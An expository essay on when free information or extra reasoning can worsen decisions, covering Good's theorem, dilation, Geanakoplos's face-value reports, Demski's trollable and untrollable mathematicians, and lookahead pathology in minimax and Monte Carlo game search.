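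Good's theorem compares choosing now with choosing after a particular experiment, however small, whereas convergence is about what happens as the sample grows without limit. A small sample can lead someone away from the right answer. Suppose θ is 0.64, and someone who has narrowed it down to 0.64 or 0.36 has credence 0.55 in 0.64 and wins 1 for picking the value closer to the truth. If they pick now, they win. If they first look at one random point, they will pick 0.64 if it is inside the square and 0.36 if it is outside, so they have a 36% chance of giving up the right answer. By their own credences the point is still worth seeing, since it raises their chance of winning from 0.55 to 0.64. Good's theorem guarantees only that looking first won't lower their chance of winning as judged by their own credences, not that it won't lower their chance given the true value of θ.

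An incoherent agent may get even the second comparison wrong. Like the player with credence 0.05 in each of the ten digits, they may undervalue a free sample and turn it down, so they never collect the data that would have corrected them.

### When the agent does not know how reliable the reasoning is

Most reasoning has no formula for its likelihoods. Suppose a mathematician has credence 0.5 in a conjecture $A$ and can spend a free evening thinking about it. By the end of the evening, $A$ will look either true ($E_1$) or false ($E_2$). The mathematician plans to have credence 0.9 in $A$ after $E_1$ and 0.1 after $E_2$. Correctly guessing whether $A$ is true wins 1, so guessing now has an expected value of 0.5.

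The value of the evening depends on how often true conjectures look true to this mathematician, and they have no opinion about that. Pettigrew restated Good's theorem for agents like this by using weights on the personally possible worlds in place of credences. Many sets of weights fit a credence of 0.5 in $A$, including these two:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ is true and looks true | 0.45 | 0.05 |
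| $A$ is false and looks true | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| $A$ is true and looks false | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| $A$ is false and looks false | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **Credence in $A$ now** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Chance that $A$ looks true, if it is true** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Value of thinking and then guessing** | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Under the second set of weights, the mathematician's judgment is nearly always wrong. That would be strange in a competent mathematician, but a credence of 0.5 in $A$ allows it. That credence also allows every weight to be 0.25, in which case the evening is worth exactly as much as an immediate guess.

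The argument about sure losses gives no reason to prefer either set. The mathematician's plan passes that argument's test because it fits the first set, and it would pass even if their judgment were backwards. Pettigrew's inequality also holds for the second set, but only for a plan made with that set. Such a plan would treat $A$'s looking true as a sign that $A$ is false. The mathematician has to settle on one plan without knowing which set is accurate. Because the sets disagree, Pettigrew's account doesn't require the mathematician either to think first or to guess immediately.

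If the mathematician had judged a hundred similar conjectures and been right about ninety of them, that track record would give them good reason to use the first set. The theorem would then apply, but this would assume that the new conjecture resembles the old ones.

Some decision theorists would keep both sets. They represent an uncertain agent by a collection of probability functions, an *imprecise credence*, and update each function separately. If $A$ looks true, its probability becomes 0.9 under the first set and 0.1 under the second, and if $A$ looks false, the two figures swap. Either way, a credence of exactly 0.5 spreads to a range from 0.1 to 0.9, which statisticians call *dilation*.

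Dilation can lead an agent to refuse free information. Suppose the mathematician compares acts by their lowest expected utility across the collection (Γ-maximin), and may take a guaranteed 0.4 instead of guessing. Before the evening, a guess is worth 0.5 by both sets, so the mathematician would guess. Afterwards, each guess is worth only 0.1 by one of the sets, so they would take the 0.4. A mathematician who foresees this will prefer not to think about $A$.

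The same thing can happen without any doubts about one's own reasoning. SIPTA's *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022), lecture slides from a society for the study of imprecise probability, gives an example with a fair coin. The agent knows almost nothing about an event $A$, so their credence in it ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The coin toss is independent of $A$. Let $E$ be true if the coin lands heads and $A$ is true, or tails and $A$ is false. Every function in the collection gives $E$ a probability of 0.5. But once the agent sees the coin, $E$ is true exactly when $A$ is true (if it landed heads) or exactly when $A$ is false (if it landed tails), so either way their credence in $E$ dilates to almost the whole range.

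Suppose the agent must either bet \$1 on $E$ at even odds or pay a fee of \$0.50. Before seeing the coin, they value the bet at 0 and take it. After seeing it, they might expect to lose almost \$1 on the bet, so they pay the fee. To avoid looking at the coin, the agent would even accept a worse bet that wins \$0.75 or loses \$1.25. (This bet is worth −\$0.25, not −\$0.125 as the slides have it.)

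Other rules for imprecise credences are more lenient. One permits any act that is best according to at least one function in the collection. It lets an agent who has seen the coin either keep to the bet or pay the fee.

### Reports taken at face value

An agent can also know how their information arises and fail to use that knowledge. The economist John Geanakoplos studied such agents in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (2021, written in 1989). One of his examples is the search for a proof. People who find a proof of a statement know that it is true, but those who find none often conclude nothing. Suppose a person has credence 0.5 in a statement, and their search would find a proof 80% of the time if the statement were true and never if it were false. If the search fails, their credence should fall to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. Geanakoplos compares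 people who overlook such evidence to Dr. Watson, who drew no conclusion from the fact that a dog had done nothing in the night, which Sherlock Holmes used to solve a case.

Failing to learn from the absence of a result is often harmless. Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and a search is certain to find a proof if there is one. A bet wins 1 if the statement is true and loses 2 if it is false. Someone who ignores a failed search will take the bet if they find a proof. If they don't find one, their credence stays at 0.5 and they decline the bet. Their expected gain is 0.5, the same as a perfect reasoner's.

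With more than two possible answers, it can be costly. Here is a variant of another of Geanakoplos's examples. A calculation has three possible answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, which are equally likely. A checker reports "not $c$" whenever $c$ is wrong and "not $a$" whenever $a$ is wrong, but never tests $b$. The agent can take a bet that wins 3 if the answer is $b$ and loses 2 otherwise. Without the checker, the bet is worth −1/3, so the agent declines it and gets 0. An agent who takes the reports at face value, treating the answers not yet excluded as equally likely, does the following:

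| Correct answer | Report | Answers left open | Bet seems worth | Result of betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | "not $c$" | $a$, $b$ | 0.5 | −2 |
| $b$ | "not $a$" and "not $c$" | $b$ | 3 | +3 |
| $c$ | "not $a$" | $b$, $c$ | 0.5 | −2 |

The agent always takes the bet, so the checker lowers the expected payoff from 0 to −1/3, even though it is free and every report is true. If the agent had thought about how the checker works, they would have seen that "not $c$" on its own means the answer is $a$, because the checker would have given two reports if the answer were $b$. They would then have bet only when the answer was $b$, and the checker would have been worth 1 to them.

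The agent gets the likelihoods wrong. They treat "not $c$" on its own as equally probable whether the answer is $a$ or $b$, when it is certain if the answer is $a$ and impossible if it is $b$. Geanakoplos proves that anyone who takes information at face value behaves like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with the wrong credences about which reports go with which states. The glance at the unmarked clock did harm in a similar way, but there the agent could not tell which evidence they had, whereas here they only have to notice that a report is missing to avoid the error.

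Geanakoplos also found that free information never lowers the expected payoff of an agent who takes reports at face value, provided three conditions hold. First, the agent never rules out the correct answer. Second, if a report leaves an answer open, the report the agent would get if that answer were correct rules out at least the same answers. Third, the reports are *nested*, meaning that the sets of answers left open by any two reports either have nothing in common or lie one inside the other. If any condition fails, free information lowers the agent's expected payoff in some decision.

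The checker's reports are not nested, because $\{a, b\}$ and $\{b, c\}$ share only $b$. The possibility of $b$ makes the bet look good after either single report, although $b$ is not the answer in either case. Suppose instead that the checker tests $c$ first, and tests $a$ only if it rules out $c$. If the answer is $c$, the agent hears nothing, still thinks all three answers equally likely, and declines the bet. If the answer is $a$ or $b$, they bet as before. The expected payoff is then (−2 + 3 + 0)/3 = 1/3, which is better than having no checker.

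Nested reports are safe because the agent's choices improve in stages. Without any report, the agent here would decline. After hearing "not $c$", they choose an act that is at least as good on average over $a$ and $b$. If they also hear "not $a$", they choose an act that is at least as good when the answer is $b$, and their choice when the answer is $a$ stays the same. Each change is at least as good on average over the group of answers it applies to, so the total expected value cannot fall. It can fall when the groups overlap without being nested, because the same favourable answer can then justify several changes, but the agent benefits from it only once.

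Nesting alone is not enough. Suppose an agent thinks $a$, $b$ and $c$ are equally likely, and a bet wins 3 on $c$ and loses 2 on $a$ or $b$. A checker reports "not $a$" when the answer is $b$ and otherwise reports nothing. With no report, the agent declines the bet. After a report of "not $a$", they think $b$ and $c$ are equally likely and accept. They therefore bet only when the answer is $b$ and they lose, which gives an expected payoff of −2/3. This checker violates the requirement that the agent could also rule out $a$ if the answer were $c$.

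According to Geanakoplos, the economist Hyun Song Shin suggested in 1987 that knowledge derived from axioms by logical deduction has to meet only the first two conditions. If so, deduction alone does not ensure that what one learns is nested, though a fixed routine can. Geanakoplos shows that information that is nested and never rules out the truth is equivalent to that of someone who answers a list of yes-or-no questions in the same order every time and stops at some point. People who expect to overlook silences therefore have a reason to check possibilities in a fixed order.

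### Proofs that someone has selected

The checker followed a mechanical rule, but someone who wants to mislead can choose which truths to report. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski, a researcher on logical uncertainty, calls such a person a troll and shows how much influence a troll could have over an agent that conditionalizes on every theorem it sees.

Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in a statement φ and independent credence 1/2 in another statement ψ, so each of the four combinations has credence 1/4. The troll shows the agent a proof that φ implies ψ, which excludes the combination in which φ is true and ψ is false. φ is true in one of the remaining three, so the credence in φ falls to 1/3. In general, the proof multiplies the odds on φ by the agent's credence in ψ given φ, here 1/2. After three such proofs, with three independent statements in place of ψ, the odds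 have fallen from 1 to 1/8 and the credence in φ from 1/2 to 1/9.

Such an update can be reasonable. Demski gives the example of the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that most mathematicians accept. The axiom implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski theorem). Someone who finds this hard to believe may well become less confident in the axiom.

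But a troll only needs to find a theorem ψ that the agent does not yet recognise as one, rather than a surprising consequence of φ. In the sense of "implies" used here, any statement implies a theorem, so a proof of ψ is also a proof that φ implies ψ, and it reveals nothing about φ. A suitable ψ always exists if a computer can calculate the agent's credences. Suppose that, given φ, the agent had credence above 1/2 in every theorem of arithmetic and 1/2 or less in every statement that arithmetic refutes. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable statements by checking the agent's credences, but logicians have proved that no program can do this. So either some theorem has credence 1/2 or less, or some refutable statement has credence above 1/2, in which case its negation is a theorem with credence below 1/2.

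The troll can therefore halve the odds on φ as often as they like, and can also double them by showing that some refutable statement implies φ. The argument, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, assumes that the agent respects the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and never gives a theorem credence 0. If neither φ nor its negation has a proof, the troll can keep the agent's credence swinging between values near 0 and values near 1 forever. If φ has a proof or a refutation, that will eventually settle the matter, but until then the troll can make the agent as confident as they like in the wrong answer. Selected proofs can thus keep an agent who conditionalizes perfectly from settling on any credence, even though random sampling led an incoherent agent to the truth.

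The manipulation can make an agent lose by looking at true information. Suppose the agent may take a bet that wins 1 if φ is false and loses 4 if it is true. With a credence of 1/2 in φ, they value the bet at −1.5 and decline. After the troll's proofs lower that credence to 1/9, they value it at 4/9 and accept. If the troll would have shown the same proofs whether or not φ was true, the proofs are no evidence about φ and the bet is still worth −1.5. The agent has then lost 1.5 in expectation by looking at proofs that were free and correct.

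Good's theorem does not fail here, because the agent has conditionalized on the wrong thing. They updated only on the implication, but they also learned that a particular person chose to show them a proof of it. Demski reports a colleague's comparison with a pit of coloured balls, where what one can infer about the rest from the balls one sees depends on whether someone is picking them at random. Demski also proves that a troll can manipulate agents who update on the fact that a proof exists instead of on the theorem itself, because many proofs exist that nobody would have shown them.

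A small example shows how much the selection matters. Suppose there are ten statements, each with independent credence 1/2, and every true implication has a proof. The troll looks for implications from φ to one of the ten, picks three at random from those that hold, and shows the proofs. If φ is false, all ten implications hold. If φ is true, an implication holds only when its conclusion is true, and the chance that at least three of the ten are true is 968/1024, or about 0.945. The agent is therefore almost as likely to see three proofs if φ is true as if it is false, and their credence in φ should fall only from 0.5 to about 0.49. If someone had instead fixed the same three statements in advance and then proved all three implications, the agent would see the same theorems, but the likelihoods would be 1/8 if φ is true and 1 if it is false, and the correct credence would be 1/9.

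Even without a troll, mathematicians choose which proofs to look for. Demski's greater concern is that they might mislead themselves this way, and he asks whether they need principles for deciding which proofs to look at next. For example, someone who hopes to refute a conjecture may spend months deriving its consequences and doubt it more and more, even though they would have found just as many if it were true.

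In principle, the agent could model how the troll selects proofs and allow for it, but Demski had not found a good way to do this. A follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, sketches a result that rules out some ways of doing so. It also points out that the troll does not need proofs that halve the odds. If each proof reduced the odds by only 1%, about 460 would reduce them a hundredfold.

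### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a set of starting credences, found by Sam Eisenstat, that a troll can manipulate only within limits. The credences come from an imagined process in which Nature announces sentences one at a time, drawing each at random from a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence positive probability. Nature discards any sentence that contradicts the earlier announcements by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone, and draws again. The agent's credence in a sentence is the probability that Nature will announce it at some point. When the agent sees a proof of a sentence, they conditionalize on that sentence being the next announcement, not merely on its being true.

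As long as the announcements have not settled a sentence $S$, Nature may announce either $S$ or its negation next. The agent's credence in $S$ therefore always satisfies

$$\mu(S) \;\le\; \Pr(S) \;\le\; 1-\mu(\text{not-}S).$$

If μ gives φ and its negation a probability of 0.1 each, no sequence of proofs can move the credence in φ below 0.1 or above 0.9 until the announcements settle φ.

A simplified case shows how the credence changes within these limits. Suppose Nature has announced that φ implies ψ, and from then on will announce only φ, ψ and their negations, with equal probability. If φ comes next, φ is settled as true. If not-φ comes next, it is settled as false. If not-ψ comes next, it is also settled as false, because φ would now contradict the announcements. If ψ comes next, φ and its negation are still equally likely. The credence in φ is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. With further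 implications from φ to other statements, again with equal probabilities for all the sentences involved, the credences are:

| Implications shown | Taking theorems at face value | Eisenstat's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

Eisenstat's credences also converge to fixed values as the agent sees more theorems, even for sentences that no one ever proves or refutes. These values depend on which theorems the agent eventually sees, not on their order. To see why, take a finite collection of sentences so large that Nature will almost certainly announce φ or not-φ before any unsettled sentence outside the collection. After some finite time, the agent has seen every logical connection within the collection that they will ever see. A later theorem connecting φ to a sentence outside the collection hardly matters, because Nature will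 probably settle φ first. A troll can therefore delay convergence but not prevent it.

This agent has what Good's proof needs: a single set of credences covering both sentences and announcements, a likelihood for every announcement, and exactly one announcement at each step. If the agent's acts have definite utilities for each way the announcements could go, the agent never expects to lose by waiting for another free announcement. But updating can be slow, because the known ways of checking for contradictions can take time that grows exponentially with the number of sentences. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* explores adding other checks, such as one for conflicts with the output of a program that the agent trusts.

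The guarantee is relative to the agent's own likelihoods, as it was for the player who wrongly thought that the metal detector was reliable. Eisenstat's agent assumes that Nature draws sentences from μ, whoever is choosing them. A discussion of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn account of the result, points out that the agent expects the next proof to be an ordinary draw from μ however one-sided the earlier ones have been, and never learns that someone is selecting them. In the simplified case, three proofs lower the agent's credence in φ to 0.23, when it should have stayed at 0.5 because a troll would have shown those proofs in any event.

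The limits on manipulation are also weak for most sentences. The probabilities in μ add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a probability above 1%. For all the others, the lower limit on the agent's credence is 1% or less, and a troll may be able to push the credence down almost to that limit.

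## Game programs that search deeper and choose worse

Extra calculation can do harm even when no one has selected its results. Around 1980, the computer scientists Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently found games in which a program chooses worse moves the further ahead it searches. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) reported that deeper search made decisions "more and more random". The effect, called *game-tree pathology* or *lookahead pathology*, surprised researchers because chess programs had grown stronger by searching deeper. It also seems to conflict with Good's theorem, since the decisions get worse even if we ignore the time and computation the search takes.

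### How a program looks ahead

In a game without chance or hidden information, such as chess, and ignoring draws, every position is either winning or losing for the program if both sides play perfectly. One can find out which by working backwards from the ends of the game. On the program's turn, a position is winning for the program if at least one move leads to another winning position. On the opponent's turn, it is winning for the program only if every move does. This procedure is called *minimax*, because the program picks the move with the maximum value for itself and the opponent picks the move with the minimum.

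In most games this would take far too long. Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, cites an estimate that a computer would need 100 centuries to work out the opening position of chess, even under very favourable assumptions. A program therefore looks only a few moves ahead and applies a *static evaluation function* to the positions it reaches. This quick formula scores a position without looking further, for example by comparing the pieces each side has left. The program then works backwards from these estimates by the minimax rule, as if they were exact.

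### Two evaluations can be worse than one

Suppose the evaluation function is wrong 10% of the time at every depth, and its errors are independent. The program has to evaluate a position in which the opponent has two possible replies. If it evaluates the position directly, it has a 10% chance of error. If it instead evaluates the positions after the two replies, and both are winning for the program, it must get both right to classify the original position correctly. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the program is wrong 19% of the time.

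Looking ahead works better when the position is losing. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, give a formula for each case, where $e$ is the error rate of a single evaluation:

| Replies (for the program) | Position (for the program) | Error after looking ahead | If $e$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both winning | Winning | $1-(1-e)^2$ | 0.19 |
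| One winning, one losing | Losing | $e(1-e)$ | 0.09 |
| Both losing | Losing | $e^2$ | 0.01 |

Whether looking ahead helps on average depends on how common each case is. Beal's analysis from 1980 assumes that the values of neighbouring positions are independent, and that the player to move is losing in the same proportion of positions at every depth. With two moves per turn, this proportion must be about 0.382. A player is losing only if both moves lead to positions that are winning for the other side, and (1 − 0.382)² = 0.382. The three cases in the table then have probabilities of 0.382, 0.472 and 0.146, and the average error is

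$$0.382 \times 0.19 + 0.472 \times 0.09 + 0.146 \times 0.01 \approx 0.117.$$

Looking one move ahead raises the error rate from 10% to 11.7%, and looking two moves ahead raises it to 14.1%. Beal found that when error rates are small, each extra move of look-ahead multiplies the error rate by 1.24 if players have two moves to choose from each turn, and by 2.82 if they have forty.

The program's choice of move also gets worse. Suppose one of its two moves leads to a winning position and the other to a losing one, and the program picks at random if they look equally good. It chooses correctly 90% of the time if it evaluates the two positions directly, but only 87% of the time if it evaluates the opponent's replies instead.

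### Treating evaluations as evidence

Minimax is the right rule for exact values, but a program that applies it to estimates treats them as error-free and so uses the wrong likelihoods. Suppose the opponent has ten replies, which are equally likely to be all winning or all losing for the program, and each evaluation has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. If all ten replies are winning, there is a 65% chance that the program will misjudge at least one of them, and minimax will then judge the position to be losing. But when nine replies are evaluated as winning and one as losing, the all-winning case is about 43 million times as likely as the all-losing case.

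The program also discards its evaluation of the original position. Good's theorem compares a choice based on some evidence with a choice based on the same evidence plus more. A program that looks ahead and discards its first estimate has replaced one piece of evidence with another, so the theorem doesn't imply that its choice will improve.

Both mistakes can be corrected. In the example with two replies, suppose the program keeps its first evaluation and treats all three evaluations as reports with a 10% error rate. Its credences are then:

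| First evaluation | Evaluations of the replies | Position is winning | Position is losing | Best verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | Both winning | 0.278 | 0.004 | Winning |
| Winning | One of each | 0.062 | 0.041 | Winning |
| Winning | Both losing | 0.003 | 0.016 | Losing |
| Losing | Both winning | 0.031 | 0.040 | Losing |
| Losing | One of each | 0.007 | 0.372 | Losing |
| Losing | Both losing | 0.000 | 0.145 | Losing |

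The program should choose the verdict with the larger credence in each row. The sum of these larger credences is how often it is right, 91.3% of the time, compared with 90% for the first evaluation alone and 88.3% for minimax. The replies change the first verdict only in the third row, where both contradict it. Minimax would wrongly reverse the first evaluation in the second and fourth rows.

Good's theorem therefore holds for this program. Since its credences match how often each case occurs in the game, the theorem also guarantees that further free evaluations will not lower the proportion of verdicts the program gets right.

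Researchers have proposed several less complete corrections. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who analysed the pathology in the early 1980s, suggested treating each evaluation as a probability of winning. If the opponent has two replies, and each independently leads to a winning position with probability 0.9, the position before them has a probability of 0.81. This *product rule* keeps track of the uncertainty but still discards the earlier evaluation. Beal's *consistency search* stops at a position if the direct evaluation agrees with the result of looking one move further. If each is wrong with a small probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is $p^2$. Beal points out that two methods already common in chess programs work in much the same way.

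The assumption of independent errors is doubtful, as Beal acknowledges and as Zuckerman and colleagues do too. A function that overvalues a position will often overvalue the positions that follow it, for the same reason. Agreement between evaluations is then weaker evidence than the table implies, and a program that relied on the table would be overconfident. To keep the theorem's guarantee, the program needs the probability of each combination of evaluations, not just how often a single evaluation is wrong.

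### Experiments with board-splitting games

Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, studied a game that Pearl had devised to measure the efficiency of search methods. Each square of a board contains a 1 or a 0. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, the second player does the same horizontally to what remains, and they continue in turn until one square is left. The player who moved last wins if that square contains a 1, and the other player wins if it contains a 0. Nau gave each square a 1 with probability 0.382, which keeps long games from becoming an almost certain win for one side. The evaluation function counted the 1s on the remaining board.

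Nau calculated how often a program would choose correctly when one move wins and the other loses. With 15 moves left, a program that looked one move ahead would choose correctly 58.8% of the time, and one that looked 13 moves ahead only 50.1% of the time, about chance. Looking 14 moves ahead would always give the correct move, because the search would reach boards so small that counting the 1s determines the winner. In games with seven or fewer moves left, deeper search tended to help. Simulations with 3,200 random games of each length agreed with the calculations to within 4%.

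The evaluation function became more accurate towards the end of the game, so it did not cause the decline. Looking one move ahead gave the correct choice 58.8% of the time with 15 moves left and 94.7% of the time with three moves left. Deeper searches therefore started from more accurate evaluations, but minimax still produced worse decisions from them.

Nau then changed only how the squares received their values. In the new version, each possible move has a random value of +1 or −1, and a square contains a 1 if the values of the moves leading to it add up to more than zero. Positions that share most of their history therefore tend to have similar values. The pathology disappeared in this version. With 14 moves left, the program chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it looked one move ahead and 98.1% of the time when it looked 12 moves ahead.

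Zuckerman and colleagues used both versions to test a method called *error-minimizing minimax*, which estimates the error rate of each verdict and uses the direct evaluation wherever that is more reliable. In the earlier example, when both replies look winning, it would use the direct evaluation, with its 10% error rate, instead of the minimax verdict, with its 19% error rate. In 5,000 of Pearl's games, with an evaluation function that was wrong 20% of the time, it made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax when both searched seven moves ahead. In Nau's second version, where minimax works well, the two methods performed about equally.

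The method still chooses between two pieces of evidence instead of combining them. When the direct evaluation and both replies all indicate a win, the credences in the table imply an error rate below 2%, not 10%. The method also takes more computing. Ordinary minimax programs can skip positions that cannot affect the result (alpha-beta pruning), but error-minimizing minimax must visit them to estimate its errors.

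### Why chess programs usually benefit

In chess, as in Nau's second game, a move changes only a small part of the position, so neighbouring positions tend to have the same value. This makes minimax much more reliable over two moves. Suppose it is the program's turn, each player has two moves, and all four positions two moves ahead are winning for the program. The program has a 19% chance of misjudging the position after each of its own moves. But it needs only one winning move, so it misjudges the current position only if it misjudges both of these, with probability 0.19² ≈ 3.6%. If all four positions are losing, the probability of error is 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%. Both are well below the 10% error rate of a direct evaluation.

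Beal added this kind of clustering to the model in 1982. With 16 moves per turn, looking ahead began to help once all the moves led to the same result in about 30% of positions, beyond those expected by chance. Beal compared the model with the chess endgame of king and pawn against king, for which complete tables of results exist. For pawns on the outermost files, all the moves led to the same result in 17,773 positions, compared with about 5,000 if the values had been independent. The clustering was between 70% and 80%, depending on the pawn's file, which is enough for looking ahead to help with any number of moves per turn.

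Chess games can also end early, and a program that finds a checkmate can assign it an exact value. In a 1985 experiment, Abramson compared two evaluation functions in the same game-playing program (*A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, 2013). The pathology appeared with the function that recognised wins only at the last level of the game, but not with the one that recognised them at various levels.

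Errors may also matter less for choosing a move than for judging a position. Zuckerman and colleagues describe a study of the king and rook against king endgame in which deeper search made the values less accurate but improved the decisions. The errors shifted the values of all the moves in a similar way, so the moves stayed in much the same order.

Some chess positions also show the problem. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) reports simulations and tests on two chess endgames, the African game of kalah and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player. In the simulations, pathology was more likely when there were many moves per turn, the evaluation function had few possible values, and neighbouring positions were dissimilar. Deeper search helped overall in the chess endgames, but between 5.5% and 9.2% of their positions were pathological, compared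 with 19.7% in the 8-puzzle. Kalah showed the effect throughout the game when there were enough moves per turn, but the researchers had simplified its rules, for example by fixing the number of moves in a game. The effect does not depend on having an opponent. Zuckerman and colleagues also cite a route-finding study in which over 90% of the problems showed some degree of it.

Looking one move ahead can be less reliable than evaluating a position directly when every available move loses. Zuckerman and colleagues argue that any game both sides can win must have some positions like this, because either side can lose.

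### Monte Carlo tree search

Many newer programs, including the Go program AlphaGo, use *Monte Carlo tree search* instead of minimax to a fixed depth. Such a program adds one position at a time to the part of the game it has explored. It mostly follows moves that have done well but sometimes tries others. It values each move by the average of all its evaluations of positions that follow that move.

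Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested the most common version of this method on artificial games. In these games, whenever the player to move can win, one move is sure to preserve the win, and each other move loses it with a fixed probability, the *critical rate*. For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games up to 50 moves long and gave the program between 10 and 100,000 rounds of search. With a critical rate of 1, the pathology appeared under every setting they tried. At 0.9, it appeared mainly when there were many moves per turn and the program explored widely, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

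Nguyen and Ramanujan also prove that when the critical rate is 1 and the program explores widely enough, the pathology occurs even if every evaluation is correct. Suppose each player has two moves, and the program must choose between a winning move and a losing one. The proportions of winning positions after each are:

| Further moves played | After the winning move | After the losing move | Difference |
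|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |

The difference halves with every further move. A program that explores all the moves evenly therefore averages over more and more positions that barely distinguish its two options, and its choice approaches a guess. Yet it had the right answer after evaluating only the two positions that directly follow its own moves. Here the information is free and true, and the harm comes entirely from averaging it. A program that conditionalized on those first two evaluations, and correctly treated them as exact, would have no reason to change its choice however many more positions it evaluated.

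Nguyen and Ramanujan used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to estimate critical rates in chess. The rate was above 0.9 in about 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled. In positions from later in the game, most rates were either above 0.9 or below 0.1. Parts of chess may therefore resemble the artificial games in which the pathology is strongest, but Nguyen and Ramanujan did not test whether Monte Carlo tree search plays chess worse with more time. They recommend that anyone using the method first measure how its decisions change with the amount of search.

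## Expecting one's later credences to average to the present ones

The game programs did worse by looking ahead because they misjudged how reliable their own evaluations were. Someone about to think hard about a problem is often in a weaker position, and may be unable to list the possible results, let alone say how probable each one is. The most general version of Good's theorem, which Skyrms proved, needs neither the list nor the probabilities. The agent only has to trust their later credences, in a sense that one equation makes exact. Skyrms arrived at it through a rule for uncertain evidence.

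### Jeffrey's rule and Graves's theorem

Conditionalization applies when the agent becomes certain of something. But a mathematician who skims a long proof of a lemma $L$ may only become more confident in it. Suppose their credence in $L$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and that they have credence 0.9 in a conjecture $C$ given $L$ and 0.2 given not-$L$. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that they keep these two conditional credences fixed and change only the weights on them. If $\Pr$ stands for the old credences and $p$ for the new ones,

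$$p(C) = p(L)\Pr(C \mid L) + p(\text{not-}L)\Pr(C \mid \text{not-}L).$$

The credence in $C$ rises from 0.55 to 0.76. Conditionalization is the special case in which $p(L)$ is 1 or 0.

Good's proof does not cover this case, since the mathematician may have no sentence that describes what skimming the proof was like, and so no result $e_k$ to conditionalize on. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to agents who follow Jeffrey's rule. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* divides Graves's argument into two steps. Graves first adds sentences about the agent's later credences to the possibilities the agent considers. The mathematician cannot describe the experience in advance, but can consider the sentence "I will end with credence 0.8 in $L$". Graves then shows that, under certain conditions, conditionalizing on such a sentence has the same effect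 as applying Jeffrey's rule without the added sentences.

Suppose the mathematician thinks they will end with credence 0.8 or 0.2 in $L$, with equal probability. The argument needs two assumptions. Supposing that they end with 0.8, their present credence in $L$ must be 0.8, and likewise for 0.2. And once the truth about $L$ is given, the credence they end with must tell them nothing more about $C$. Their present credences are then:

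| | $L$ true | $L$ false | Total | Credence in $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End with 0.8 in $L$ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| End with 0.2 in $L$ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.34 |

The two endings now serve as experimental results, and Good's proof holds. Suppose a ticket costs 0.6 and pays 1 if $C$ is true. The mathematician would decline it now. After skimming the proof, they would buy it in the first case, for an expected gain of 0.16, so skimming has an expected value of 0.08.

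The table also contains likelihoods. If $L$ is true, the mathematician has a 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 chance of ending with credence 0.8. This number follows from the assumption that they trust their later credences, so they didn't have to estimate how often correct proofs persuade them.

*The Value of Uncertain Evidence* challenges both of Graves's moves and offers a less demanding method. The agent judges only how much more probable the experience would be if $L$ were true than if it were false. A ratio of 4 to 1 raises the credence in $L$ from 0.5 to 0.8. This agent needs no credences about their future credences but must again have an opinion about how reliable their impressions are.

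### Condition M

Skyrms noticed that the theorem does not really depend on Jeffrey's rule. When there are finitely many worlds and the agent gives each of them some credence, every change of credence fits the rule, provided one applies it to descriptions of single worlds. The rule then excludes nothing, and what remains is the assumption that the agent trusts their later credences. Let $p_f$ be the credences the agent will have afterwards, and $p$ any particular set of credences that $p_f$ might turn out to be. *Condition M* requires, for every statement $q$,

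$$\Pr(q \mid p_f = p) = p(q).$$

The condition does not restrict how the agent's credences change. The agent may be about to make an observation they cannot describe, or may be, in Skyrms's words, "just going to think about some subject matter". Skyrms had Good's dynamic probability in mind. Good's weakened axiom put almost no constraint on how a person's credences before a calculation should relate to those after it, and M supplies one.

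The proof uses the expected utility of the best act, as a function of the credences $p$:

$$V(p) = \max_j \sum_i p(K_i)\,U(A_j \,\&\, K_i).$$

The function $V$ is convex, meaning that its value at an average of two sets of credences is never more than the average of its values at the two sets. Any one act's expected utility at the average is exactly the average of its expected utilities at the two sets. But another act may be better than the one that is best at the average at one or both sets, and $V$ is then higher there than the first act's expected utility. Ramsey's sagging curve shows $V$ for a single uncertain statement.

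M also implies that the agent's present credences are the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each is:

$$\sum_p \Pr(p_f = p)\,p(q) = \sum_p \Pr(p_f = p)\Pr(q \mid p_f = p) = \Pr(q).$$

Jensen's inequality extends convexity from two points to any weighted average. Writing $E$ for the agent's present expectation,

$$E[V(p_f)] \;\ge\; V(E[p_f]) = V(\Pr).$$

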